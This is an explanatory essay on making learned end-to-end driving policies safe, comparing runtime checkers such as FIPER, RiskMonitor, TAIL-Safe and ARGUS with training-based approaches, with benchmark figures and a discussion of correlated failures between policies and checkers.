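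Random network distillation avoids assumptions about how the features are distributed. Engineers create a network *g* with random weights and never train it. They then train a second network *f* to reproduce *g*'s output on familiar data. Since *g* computes something arbitrary, *f* has no way of knowing its output for inputs unlike those it practised on, and the error

‖*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)‖²

tends to be large for unfamiliar input.

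A third method trains several policies from different random starting points and measures how much their outputs differ. The training data makes the outputs similar in familiar scenes but doesn't constrain them elsewhere. Filos and colleagues applied this idea to driving in 2020. Several imitation-trained models scored each candidate plan, and the most cautious version of the method judged each plan by its lowest score.

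All three methods measure unfamiliarity, which is only loosely related to danger. In Fail2Drive, strange textures on stop signs didn't affect three of the four policies, so a detector that stopped the car when it saw them would mostly have done so unnecessarily. SimLingo also failed on a fifth of the familiar routes, where such a detector might not have triggered. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector that measures the distance to the nearest cluster of familiar features. It raised a false alarm in 76% of successful runs.

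Disagreement between copies of a policy is a poor warning sign for a different reason, which is that the copies can make the same mistake. Ahmed and Begum trained five copies of a policy and tried to detect failures from the variance of their actions. The detector scored a failing case higher than a safe one only 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the policy failed in familiar conditions, the copies tended to choose the same wrong action.

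### Predicting failure from uncertain actions

Römer and colleagues' method, FIPER, combines a measure of how unfamiliar the input is with a measure of how uncertain the policy is about what to do. It works with policies that can generate many different actions for the same observation, such as diffusion models. FIPER estimates the uncertainty by drawing a batch of action sequences from the policy and measuring how scattered they are.

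FIPER measures scatter by sorting the sampled actions into bins and calculating their entropy, which is low when the samples concentrate in a few bins. Two equally full bins have an entropy of 1 bit, and sixteen have 4 bits. FIPER uses entropy because variance would be misleading. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle one metre to the left or right, and half of the samples choose each side. The variance is 1 square metre, although both choices are good. If the samples were instead spread evenly across the two metres between those paths, many would hit the obstacle, but the variance would fall to about a third of a square metre.

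The other score comes from random network distillation applied to the policy's image features. FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. It needs just a few successful runs and no examples of failure.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five robot tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. It flagged 92% of the failed runs, on average after 30% of the allotted time, but also raised false alarms on 35% of the successful runs. When either score alone was enough to trigger an alarm, it caught nearly every failure but raised false alarms on 95% of the successful runs.

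These were single tasks with camera-based policies, and none involved driving. The method also needs a policy that can produce a range of actions, so it has nothing to measure when a driving policy outputs only one path per image. Even with a policy that can produce many paths, sampling them takes computing time while the car is moving.

### What a threshold can guarantee

Every detector of this kind produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the car reacts. Conformal prediction sets that threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms.

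Suppose engineers record 50 successful runs and note the highest score in each. If a new successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to hold any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The engineers set the threshold at the 46th-lowest recorded score. The new run then triggers a false alarm only if it lands in one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%. In general, with *n* runs and a tolerated false-alarm probability α, the threshold is the recorded score with rank

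⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A limit of 1% takes at least 99 runs. With ten, the number that Römer and colleagues had for each of their real-world tasks, the lowest limit anyone can guarantee is 1 in 11.

The proof does not assume anything about how the scores are distributed, or even that the detector works. A detector that assigned scores at random would meet the same limit on false alarms and would catch about 10% of failures. The guarantee does not limit missed hazards. A similar limit on those would require a sample of dangerous actions that resembles the ones the policy will produce, and engineers who had such a sample could also train the policy on it.

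"Under the same conditions" is an equally serious restriction. If the engineers recorded their runs in summer, the limit may not hold in snow, when a detector of unfamiliar input is most needed. FIPER's best results also fall outside the guarantee, because they come from a threshold that varies over time in a way the proof doesn't cover. Of the two versions the proof does cover, one caught 72% of failures and cleared 84% of successes, and the other caught 59% and cleared 87%. Even for these, the proof strictly requires separate runs for training the detector and setting the threshold. Römer and colleagues used the same runs for both because it worked well in practice.

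### Rare dangers and frequent alarms

A limit of 1% on false alarms sounds strict, but it isn't when dangerous actions are rare. Take a checker that catches 99% of dangerous actions and raises a false alarm for 1% of safe ones, and suppose that one decision in 100,000 is dangerous. Out of 10 million decisions, 100 are dangerous and the checker catches 99 of them. It also raises a false alarm for 1% of the other 9,999,900, which is 99,999 times. The share of alarms that are right is

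99 / (99 + 99,999) ≈ 0.001

or about one in 1,000. At ten decisions a second, the car would brake for no reason every ten seconds on average, and for a good reason about once in 2.8 hours.

For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%. Improving the policy lowers the share of alarms that are right. If only one decision in 10 million were dangerous, about one in 100,000 of the same checker's alarms would be right.

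Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur once in a million decisions instead of once in 100. But successive camera images are nearly identical, so a shadow that causes one false alarm is likely to cause the next two. Waiting also uses up braking distance, since a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in three tenths of a second.

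### Estimating the collision risk of a planned path

A checker can directly estimate whether a planned path will end in a collision, rather than infer the danger from unfamiliarity or uncertainty. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents such a checker, RiskMonitor, for the planners UniAD and VAD.

During training, these planners incur a penalty whenever the planned path comes too close to where another road user later turned out to be. On the road, that position isn't known in advance, so RiskMonitor learns to predict whether the penalty would apply. In the tests on recorded driving, the threshold was one metre. RiskMonitor takes the planner's internal numerical descriptions of its own plan and of each road user's motion, and outputs a probability of collision. It doesn't change the planner.

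Xiong and colleagues compared RiskMonitor with a written rule that checks whether the planned path overlaps the planner's own predictions of other vehicles' paths. On recorded drives from nuScenes, the rule rated a dangerous UniAD plan as riskier than a safe one 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while RiskMonitor did so 80% of the time. For VAD, the figures were 60% and 92%. The rule failed mainly because of false alarms. In one scene, UniAD placed an oncoming vehicle on an empty road, and in another it predicted that a car would drive opposite to its actual direction.

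This is the clearest evidence here that a learned checker can catch problems that rules miss. But the rule's accuracy depended on the predictions it received, and a rule-based checker with its own lidar might not have reported the oncoming vehicle.

The closed-loop test used simulated near-crash scenarios, and the car braked as hard as possible when RiskMonitor's estimate exceeded a threshold. The table compares the resulting collision rates with those of UniAD, both with and without its step for moving the path away from obstacles, and those of a simple rule that braked whenever UniAD detected an object in a corridor ahead.

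| Scenario | UniAD alone | UniAD with path correction | Simple braking rule | UniAD with RiskMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 87.8% | 34.8% | 9.6% | 9.0% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 98.4% | 92.4% | 100% | 53.0% |
| Vehicle from the side | 79.6% | 78.8% | 100% | 7.0% |
| Average | 88.6% | 68.7% | 69.9% | 23.0% |

The 66.5% reduction that Xiong and colleagues report is the drop from 68.7% to 23.0%. The learned checker was hardly better than the simple rule for stationary obstacles. Its advantage came from moving vehicles, where it has to anticipate what other drivers will do. Xiong and colleagues also show a case in which UniAD failed to detect a bus directly ahead. UniAD's internal description contained no bus, so RiskMonitor predicted no collision, and the car crashed.

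Every scenario in this test contained a threat, so the test barely penalized unnecessary braking. Such braking would matter a great deal on ordinary roads. When RiskMonitor was tested with VAD on nuScenes, 45.6% of its alarms were correct at the setting that catches half of the dangerous plans. About 6% of all plans in that test counted as dangerous, which implies false alarms for roughly 4% of the safe ones. If one plan in 100,000 were dangerous and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 8,000 would be correct.

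### Learning which actions lead to trouble later

An action can look harmless now but leave no safe option later, as when a car enters a bend too fast. Pek and Althoff's checker deals with this by calculating an emergency path. TAIL-Safe instead learns a value function that estimates how bad the situation will get if the policy takes a given action and then continues as usual.

Let *h*(*s*, *a*) be a safety score for taking action *a* in situation *s*, negative when something is wrong. If *s*′ is the next situation and π(*s*′) the policy's action there, the value is

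*Q*(*s*, *a*) = min(*h*(*s*, *a*), γ*Q*(*s*′, π(*s*′)))

where γ is a factor that can give later steps less weight. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up scores, so a good start can compensate for a bad end. With a minimum it can't. Suppose that a car entering a bend would score 0.6 now, 0.3 a second later and −0.2 when it leaves the lane. With γ = 1, the value is already −0.2 at the start, while there is still time to brake.

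Ahmed and Begum's robot arm picks up sweets, so their score *h* combines whether the target is in view, whether it looks familiar and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. A checker of this kind needs examples of failure, so Ahmed and Begum built a virtual copy of the table from 100 photographs and disturbed the policy in it about 500 times per task. About 40% of the runs failed. When the value of a proposed action is negative, TAIL-Safe shifts the action in small steps in the direction that raises the value fastest, stopping when the value is positive or after ten steps. The barrier function in the previous section corrects commands in a similar way, but it calculates the safety margin from the laws of motion.

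Detecting a dangerous action was much easier than correcting it. A learned barrier function that Ahmed and Begum tried for comparison ranked dangerous cases above safe ones 98.7% of the time. But its output was almost flat across the dangerous region, so it gave no useful direction for a correction, and only 6.9% of its corrections succeeded. TAIL-Safe trains its value function to have a slope around the demonstrated actions.

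Under disturbances, the policy alone succeeded in 20% to 25% of runs. With TAIL-Safe, it succeeded in every run, including 50 real runs for each of the two tasks. By the rule of three, 50 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%. The result also holds only for disturbances like those in training, which moved objects by up to 5 centimetres and turned them by up to 30 degrees. Ahmed and Begum found that the value function became unreliable beyond that range. The virtual copy had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. An equivalent for driving would have to learn from simulated crashes and work in a far wider range of conditions than those on a tabletop.

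### Combining several hazard monitors

*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues) uses a learned network to turn camera images into an overhead map of the surroundings. Hand-written formulas then project the movement of the car and everyone else three seconds ahead. They gradually enlarge the outlines of vehicles, up to double for other cars, to allow for prediction errors. One monitor checks for overlapping outlines, a second for stop signs and red lights that the car is about to run, and a third for a car that has stopped without reason.

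ARGUS takes control when four of the last five checks detect a collision or stop-signal hazard. Its fallback is a second, simpler driving system that steers around obstacles and adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. ARGUS returns control after 20 checks without a hazard. Wang and colleagues tested it with three end-to-end policies on the Bench2Drive routes, then repeated the test using exact object positions from the simulator instead of the learned map.

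| Policy | Success Rate alone | with ARGUS | with ARGUS and exact data | Collisions per km alone | with ARGUS | with ARGUS and exact data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% | 32.7% | 38.6% | 8.23 | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| UniAD | 14.1% | 39.6% | 52.3% | 10.66 | 4.90 | 3.90 |
| VAD | 17.3% | 39.1% | 44.6% | 10.67 | 5.16 | 4.14 |

Collisions fell by about half. The headline figure of 64.38% fewer violations is higher because it also averages in ignored stop signals, stalled cars and a second set of routes. Using exact data removed at most one more collision per kilometre, so most of the remaining collisions don't come from errors in the learned map. Either the formulas failed to predict them or the fallback couldn't prevent them.

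On average, 94% of violations had a takeover in the three seconds before them, and 64% of takeovers were necessary by the same measure. These results depend on the rule of four checks out of five. In a smaller trial with UniAD on ten routes, only 30% of takeovers were necessary when the checker acted on every report, and it missed half of the violations when it waited for eight out of ten. Waiting for more checks also delays the takeover. Building the map took about 0.37 seconds per image on the researchers' computers. If a real car ran its checks one after another at that speed, four of them would take almost 1.5 seconds, in which the car would travel about 20 metres at 50 km/h.

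Wang and colleagues also give a proof that the car stays safe under ARGUS if it perceives its surroundings accurately and moves as the formulas predict. A real car would not meet that condition, because their fallback sets its braking parameter to 20 m/s², two and a half times the 8 m/s² that the earlier examples used for hard braking.

### Who checks the checker

The obvious objection to all of these designs is that a learned checker is another network that nobody can analyse completely. If we distrust the policy because it might make rare errors, we should distrust the checker for the same reason, and a third network supervising the checker would have the same problem.

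One reply is that the checker has a narrower task, because it only answers yes or no about one path, while the policy has to find a good path among many. Engineers can also test those answers by collecting dangerous paths and counting how many the checker approves. But judging a path near a pedestrian still requires predicting what the pedestrian will do, which is often the hardest part of driving. Engineers would also have to test the checker again, and probably retrain it, each time they retrained the policy. TAIL-Safe's value function describes the future under one policy, and RiskMonitor uses the internal numbers of one planner, whereas a formula for the following distance applies to any policy.

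Advocates also argue that a checker can be trained on different data. Recordings of careful drivers, which a policy learns to imitate, contain hardly any crashes, but developers can deliberately produce many failures to train a checker on, as Ahmed and Begum did. This should help the checker recognise situations that the policy handles badly. The benefit is smaller if the checker and the policy start from the same underlying model, because they may then share blind spots. Waymo warns that without a rigorous Critic, its name for the model that reviews past driving, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". Yet Waymo derives both the Critic and the driving model from one foundation model, and it doesn't say whether its validation layer is derived from that model too.

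The strongest reply is to combine the learned checker with written rules that set hard limits. A path must then pass both, so the network can reject more paths but can never approve one that the rules forbid. However badly the network was trained, the combination misses no more hazards than the rules alone, provided that the fallback is safe. The drawback is more false interventions. If the rules wrongly reject 0.1% of safe paths and the network wrongly rejects 1%, the combination may reject up to 1.1% of safe paths.

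Waymo's mention of "hard physics-based constraints" suggests a design of this kind. But Waymo also says that the layer uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI to test paths against those constraints. It hasn't said whether ordinary code enforces the limits or a network has learned to apply them. The difference matters because limits enforced by code hold whatever the network outputs, while learned limits are only as reliable as the network's training.

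## The case for building safety into the policy

A checker, whether hand-written or trained, steps in only after the policy has proposed something dangerous, and by then it may be too late. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 14 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 16.2 metres to stop, so even with a perfect checker it hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. If the policy has learned to slow to 40 km/h beside parked vans, the car needs only 11 metres. A rule that slowed the car wherever someone might step out would apply on almost every street, but a policy might learn from training where slowing down is worthwhile.

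The main reason to build safety into the policy is that a failure that training removes needs no veto, emergency stop or fallback. Supporters also argue that a checker has less information than the policy, and that its rules are based on past failures.

### What a checker sees and what its rules cover

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker built for an end-to-end policy called TFv6. The checker reads detected objects, an overhead map, radar returns and the policy's planned waypoints. The policy works from the full camera images, which may also show that a pedestrian is looking at a phone or that a police officer is waving traffic through.

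Perception errors in the checker can lower the success rate. *AutoAgent0* (2026) combines a rule-based checker with a vision-language model that plans a way out when the checker rejects the policy's path. With a policy called SparseDriveV2, it achieved a Success Rate of 83.4% on the Fail2Drive routes. The rate rose to 90.3% when the checker received exact object data from the simulator instead of its own detections. This confirms that perception limits a checker, but it doesn't show that the policy's perception was any better. The checker took most of its object data from the detector of BridgeDrive, a stronger policy than SparseDriveV2. A policy can also fail to act on correct information, as TransFuser++ did with the vehicle parked across the road.

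One objection to hand-written safety rules is that engineers usually write a rule after seeing the crash it would have prevented. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this objection fairly directly. It leaves the policy unchanged and adds driving routines for tasks such as merging and passing obstacles, plus a safety filter on the final command. Coding agents then revise the routines using records of earlier drives. Routines revised only on other routes raised the Fail2Drive Success Rate of AutoMoT, a vision-language-action model, from 64.0% to 82.0%, and revision on Fail2Drive itself raised it to 89.0%. For SimLingo, the rate rose from 67.2% to 80.0% and then to 92.0%. About 70% of AutoMoT's gain and half of SimLingo's therefore came from code not adapted to these routes. This suggests that lessons from earlier failures carry over, though the rest of the gain depended on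 seeing failures on the new routes.

Huang and colleagues also tested how much the filter contributes by itself. They used 62 Bench2Drive routes, 18 of which they added partly because AutoMoT did badly on them. The policy succeeded on 39 routes alone, on 41 with extra perception and the safety filter, and on 60 with the complete system. Most of the gain came from carrying out the right manoeuvre rather than blocking the wrong one. However, each configuration ran only once. The comparison may also understate how many crashes the filter prevented, because a car that the filter stops safely still fails the route if it doesn't arrive in time.

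### What the developers say

Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems, which the companies say are capable of humanlike reasoning.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, explained the company's preference in October 2025 with the example of a large puddle. The car can drive through it or briefly use the oncoming lane. Entering that lane is normally dangerous, but in this example the road is visible far enough ahead to confirm that nobody is coming. Elluswamy argued that programmers can't easily write rules for such trade-offs, but a network can learn them from human driving. A checker with a fixed rule against entering the oncoming lane would force the car through the puddle, while one that tested only for collisions would let it go around. The example therefore counts against detailed rules more than against checkers in general.

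Waabi, which develops driverless lorries, describes its end-to-end system as interpretable and verifiable. Nissan announced in 2025 that its next driver-assistance system would combine Wayve's software with Nissan's own lidar-based perception. That adds a second source of evidence alongside the policy, though it can't necessarily block the policy's actions.

None of these statements rejects a separate checker, and an end-to-end design can be paired with one. NVIDIA develops end-to-end driving models and also supplies the conventional second system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. The practical disagreement is about how much safety should come from the policy and how much from what surrounds it.

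### Training on hard cases and on the policy's own failures

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, an early demonstration from Waymo, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving. They combined imitation with reinforcement learning, using a simple reward that penalised collisions and leaving the road. Imitation alone worked well in easy situations, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the most difficult test scenarios, adding reinforcement learning reduced failures by more than 38%.

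The two methods complement each other. Imitation teaches ordinary driving, which is hard to capture in a reward, and the reward provides a signal in situations that no recorded driver got into. Developers can also train on hard situations more often. If one clip in 10,000 is hard and training selects each hard clip 1,000 times as often as each other clip, hard clips make up about 9% of the clips the network trains on.

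A policy can also learn from its own failures. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) applied an updated version of DAgger to SimLingo. Collisions caused about 80% of SimLingo's failures on Bench2Drive, but its training data contained few moments when a collision was close. The researchers let SimLingo drive on public CARLA training routes, with an expert program ready to take over. In one set of drives, the expert took over after a crash or another violation, and the researchers kept the moments leading up to the violation. In another set, the expert took over near the last moment when a crash could still be avoided.

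In about 30% of the situations shortly before a collision, the usual expert's plan would still have led to a crash, because the expert braked along a fixed route and never steered around the danger. Zhong and colleagues let the expert try paths shifted to the side and kept only those that were collision-free in a short simulation. They also hid objects from the expert that SimLingo's camera couldn't see, so that SimLingo wouldn't have to imitate reactions to them.

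After this training, SimLingo's Success Rate on Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes rose from 55% to 66%. It failed about a quarter less often there, with no training on those routes and no component overriding it on the road. Its Driving Score on Longest6 v2, a test with much longer routes, doubled from 22 to 44. The simulation that selected the expert's plans was also a kind of checker, but it ran during training, with exact positions and no time pressure.

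A policy's training objective matters as much as its training examples. In *Foundation models for autonomous driving*, a 2025 presentation from Waymo, Vanhoucke warns that a model with an incomplete objective behaves undesirably at best and is a safety hazard at worst. Copying an expert's next movement is an incomplete objective because it doesn't distinguish harmless deviations from fatal ones. One remedy is to train the model further on comparisons between better and worse outputs. Vanhoucke shows a simulated road user that came too close to a pedestrian before this training and yielded afterwards. This example illustrates the effect but doesn't measure failure rates.

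### Learning without human drivers

Self-play trains a driving policy without any recorded human driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple (2025) filled a simulator with vehicles that all used the same policy, so the traffic improved as the policy did. Over 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, the policy learned to merge, yield and get through narrow gaps. It outperformed the best earlier policies on three benchmarks, some of which used recorded human traffic. In its own simulator, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

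This is the strongest evidence that training can make failures very rare. But it covers only decisions, because the policy received the positions of other road users directly and didn't have to detect them in images. The 17.5-year figure also comes from simulated traffic made up of copies of the policy. People may do things the copies never did, which is the objection Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raised against simulation.

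*DriveZero* (2026) first trains a policy by reinforcement learning on exact object data, then uses that policy to teach an end-to-end network that drives from sensor data. The first policy scored 95.8 out of 100 on NAVSIM, compared with 94.8 for the recorded human drivers and 89.1 for a rule-based planner. The end-to-end network also beat the human score. This doesn't mean that either drives more safely than a person, because NAVSIM's score is the kind of formula that reinforcement learning maximises, and the human drivers weren't trying to maximise it.

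*DriveZero* also reports that adding simulated scenes from a collection called SimScale to the training raised the combined score on a harder two-stage version of NAVSIM from 51.5 to 57.1. The gain came entirely from the more difficult second stage, where the score rose by 8.3 points, while the first-stage score fell by 1.8. Generated scenes can therefore improve driving where a policy is weak and make it slightly worse elsewhere, so developers have to retest both old and new situations.

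### Larger models and more computing

If failures fall predictably as developers add data and computing power, they can plan improvements instead of hoping for them. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) looked for such a pattern in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, using 500,000 hours of driving data. Their models predict how the car and the surrounding traffic will move. The prediction error followed a power law,

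*L* = *A* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *L* is the error, *C* is the amount of computing used in training, and *A* and *b* are constants estimated from the results. Performance in closed loop improved too. For the most efficient use of a growing computing budget, the size of the model should grow 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. Vanhoucke adds that performance also increases with the computing used while the car is driving, for example by generating more candidate movements.

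Under a power law, the error keeps falling as computing increases, but each further reduction takes more computing than the last. If *b* were 0.1, an invented value, ten times the computing would reduce the error by 21%, and halving it would take about 1,000 times the computing. The error is also an average over all recorded driving, so a model could follow the curve exactly by improving its predictions of ordinary traffic, while its errors in one situation per million hardly changed. Closed-loop results make this less likely, but only for the kinds of situation that the test includes.

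Training also can't add information that the sensors don't collect. Waymo's Thirumalai told Axios that visibility was far better when cameras, lidar and radar worked together than when any were missing, and that better AI can't fully make up for missing sensors. Axios interpreted his comments as a criticism of Tesla, which relies on cameras alone.

### Reasoning before acting

A policy might handle an unfamiliar scene better if it first identified what matters in it. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 (2025) generates a short explanation that links the scene to a driving decision, then generates a path. NVIDIA trained it on explanations tied to specific decisions, then used reinforcement learning to reward explanations that were sound and matched the path. The reinforcement learning improved the agreement between explanation and action by 37%. On difficult cases, the model planned up to 12% more accurately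 than a version that produced only a path. In road tests, the model took 99 milliseconds per decision.

Better agreement between the explanation and the action still doesn't prove that the explanation caused the action. When *CausalDriveBench* gave the later Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons, the model's path hardly changed.

Ling and colleagues made more modest use of written reasoning. Text helped SimLingo on some routes and harmed it on others, so they trained a very small network to decide at each moment whether SimLingo should write anything. The Success Rate on Bench2Drive rose from 67.3% to 76.2%. On their hardware, the average time per decision fell from 1.4 seconds to 0.55 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 19 metres in 1.4 seconds. Choosing with hindsight whether to use text for each whole route would have reached 78.4%, so fixing most of the remaining failures probably requires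 something other than better-timed text.

### Whether the tail is shrinking

Fail2Drive can be used to test whether better policies also fail less in unfamiliar situations. When Gerstenecker and colleagues published it in April 2026, the best learned policy using sensor data was TransFuser++, with a harmonic mean of 67.5 on the unfamiliar routes. On the leaderboard of 26 July, which Patiño Idarraga and colleagues reproduce, BridgeDrive led with 78.3. The table also shows the share of routes each policy failed.

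| Policy | Harmonic mean, familiar | Harmonic mean, unfamiliar | Relative drop | Failed routes, familiar | Failed routes, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16.5% | 21.5% | 38.9% |
| BevAD | 85.3 | 74.9 | 12.2% | 16.7% | 31.3% |
| TFv6 | 91.7 | 74.8 | 18.4% | 6.7% | 29.3% |
| BridgeDrive | 93.3 | 78.3 | 16.1% | 5.0% | 25.0% |

Newer policies clearly fail less often on the unfamiliar routes, where the share of failed routes fell by more than a third between TransFuser++ and BridgeDrive. However, the relative drop barely changed. The two values, 16.5% and 16.1%, are indistinguishable with 100 routes in each group.

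From TransFuser++ to BridgeDrive, failures fell by more than three quarters on familiar routes, about twice the relative drop on unfamiliar ones. TransFuser++ failed 1.8 times as often on unfamiliar routes as on familiar ones, and BridgeDrive failed five times as often. TFv6 is a similar case. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2026) introduced it after reducing the differences between what the expert program and the policy could see. It had a Driving Score of 95 on Bench2Drive but failed on 29.3% of the unfamiliar Fail2Drive routes.

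A policy can have a lower failure rate without having a smaller gap between familiar and unfamiliar routes. People on an unfamiliar road benefit if the policy fails there on 25% of routes instead of 39%, however it performs elsewhere. BevAD has the smallest gap of the four policies, but BridgeDrive is the better choice on both kinds of route. The gap matters for judging evidence because it indicates how much good results on familiar routes overstate performance on unfamiliar ones. By that measure, the newest policies need testing in unfamiliar situations at least as much as the older ones did.

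In the invented example, most of the policy's dangerous actions occur in 0.1% of its miles. If its errors fell by 77% on familiar roads and 36% in unfamiliar situations, as they did between these two policies, the total would fall by about 39%. The unfamiliar miles would then account for 97% of the remaining dangerous actions, up from 91%. Real roads may not follow the benchmark's proportions, but any policy that improves faster on familiar roads will have a growing share of its errors elsewhere.

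The rise from April to July also mostly reflects when developers entered existing designs, so extrapolating the trend would be a mistake. BridgeDrive's developers first described their method in September 2025, TFv6 appeared that December, and TransFuser++ dates from 2023, so all three designs are older than the benchmark. But this also makes the improvement more credible, because developers can't have created these designs to suit a benchmark that didn't exist yet.

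The highest scores since July come from policies combined with other components. TFv6 reached 80.6 on the unfamiliar routes with Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' checker, and its relative drop shrank to 9.8%. BridgeDrive reached 85.5 with *AutoAgent0*. Huang and colleagues report an average of 93.3 over familiar and unfamiliar routes for BridgeDrive with their routines, up from 85.8, but they had revised those routines on Fail2Drive. Gerstenecker and colleagues forbid training on these routes, and revising code on them gives the system a similar advantage without changing the network's weights.

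In *AutoAgent0*, even the best policy, BridgeDrive, made many errors that the additional components could prevent or repair. On the unfamiliar routes, they raised UniAD's harmonic mean by 35.2 points, SparseDriveV2's by 22.7 and BridgeDrive's by only 7.2. BridgeDrive alone also did better than UniAD with them, which might suggest that a good policy makes them unnecessary. But a policy that scores 78.3 has less room to improve than one that scores 33.9, and the components still cut BridgeDrive's share of failed routes by 41%, from 25.0% to 14.7%, compared with cuts of 57% for UniAD and 60% for SparseDriveV2.

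### A falling rate and a conditional guarantee

Advocates of a checker reply that a falling failure rate doesn't establish an upper limit on failures. If a future policy completed all 100 unfamiliar routes without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. Training can also undo earlier improvements, as the lower first-stage score in *DriveZero* illustrates, so each new version of the network needs new evidence.

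Supporters of a better policy can answer that no checker provides an unconditional bound either. Let *A* mean that all of a checker's assumptions hold on a given trip, for example that it detects every obstacle in time and that the brakes are as strong as it expects. Then

P(crash) ≤ P(not *A*) + P(crash | *A*)

A proof can make the last term zero for the kinds of crash it covers, but engineers still have to estimate P(not *A*) from data, just as they do for a policy's failure rate. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues state this condition for their own checker, whose corrections are safe only if perception reports the hazard correctly. They also show a case in which the policy had already steered into the oncoming lane, leaving no safe command, so the checker could only stop the car there.

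If the proof's assumptions fail once in 100,000 kilometres, the proof can't guarantee a crash rate lower than that, although most of these failures may end harmlessly. To show with 95% confidence that the assumptions fail no more often than this, engineers need 300,000 kilometres of driving without a failure.

This answer makes the two sides more equal, but the checker still has an advantage. It comes with a list of conditions under which it is safe, and engineers can look for violations, such as a late detection or a weak brake, in the records of any drive, including the many without a crash. A policy without a checker has no comparable list. Its developers can report how often it has failed and in which tests, but they can't be sure that this record applies to a new situation.

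## Can a checker catch what the policy misses?

A checker's guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and it is worth much less if those conditions tend to fail just when the policy does. A checker's average miss rate doesn't reveal this. It measures how often the checker overlooks a hazard across all the situations in a test, including many that the policy would have handled well by itself. The misses that matter are those that coincide with a dangerous proposal from the policy. If *F* means that the policy proposes a dangerous action and *M* that the checker misses it, dangerous actions get through at the rate

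P(*F*) × P(*M* | *F*)

where P(*M* | *F*) is the checker's miss rate when the policy has failed.

### How much a common cause costs

In an invented example, a policy proposes one dangerous action per million miles and a checker misses 1% of hazards. If their failures are independent, the checker also misses 1% of the policy's dangerous actions, and 10⁻⁸ per mile get through. Now suppose that 20% of the policy's failures have a cause that also blinds the checker, and that it misses 1% of the rest. The rate becomes

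10⁻⁶ × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁷

which is about 21 times as high. A better checking algorithm would hardly help. Reducing the 1% to 0.1% would lower the total by less than 4%, because nearly all the remaining dangerous actions come from the common cause. Even if only 1% of the policy's failures blinded the checker, twice as many dangerous actions would get through as with independent failures.

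A checker can fail in the same conditions as the policy even if the two share no parts. Suppose one mile in 100 is foggy and the policy fails 100 times as often in fog. The checker has its own sensors, but it misses 50% of hazards in fog and 0.5% elsewhere. Its average miss rate over all miles is about 1%. However, about half of the policy's failures happen in fog, so the checker misses about 25% of all the policy's failures.

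A learned policy's errors may be concentrated in situations where the checker's information is also bad. Tests with artificial errors can't measure this effect. Pek and Althoff made a planner choose speeds at random, so its errors were unrelated to what the sensors could detect. The checker's success showed that it could stop a bad plan when it had good information.

### Programs that fail together

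Software engineers faced the same question long before learned driving. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. This works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

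Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and had instructions not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

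At least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those tests. If failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on only about 127 tests, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Some pairs were much worse than the total suggests. Program 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 tests, and program 20, from the University of California, failed on every one of them. Program 20 failed on less than 0.1% of all tests, so an engineer relying on that average would have greatly overestimated how well it could check program 8. Other pairs did much better. Program 24 failed on 260 tests, but no program from the other university failed on any of them.

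About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found appeared in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. In their preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so copying is an unlikely explanation. One of their hypotheses was that some parts of any problem are harder, so different people make the same mistakes there.

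*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the first 200 tests. On 429 of the next million tests, at least two of these programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115. Many had calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages didn't prevent shared failures. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failures, and in 81 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same tests.

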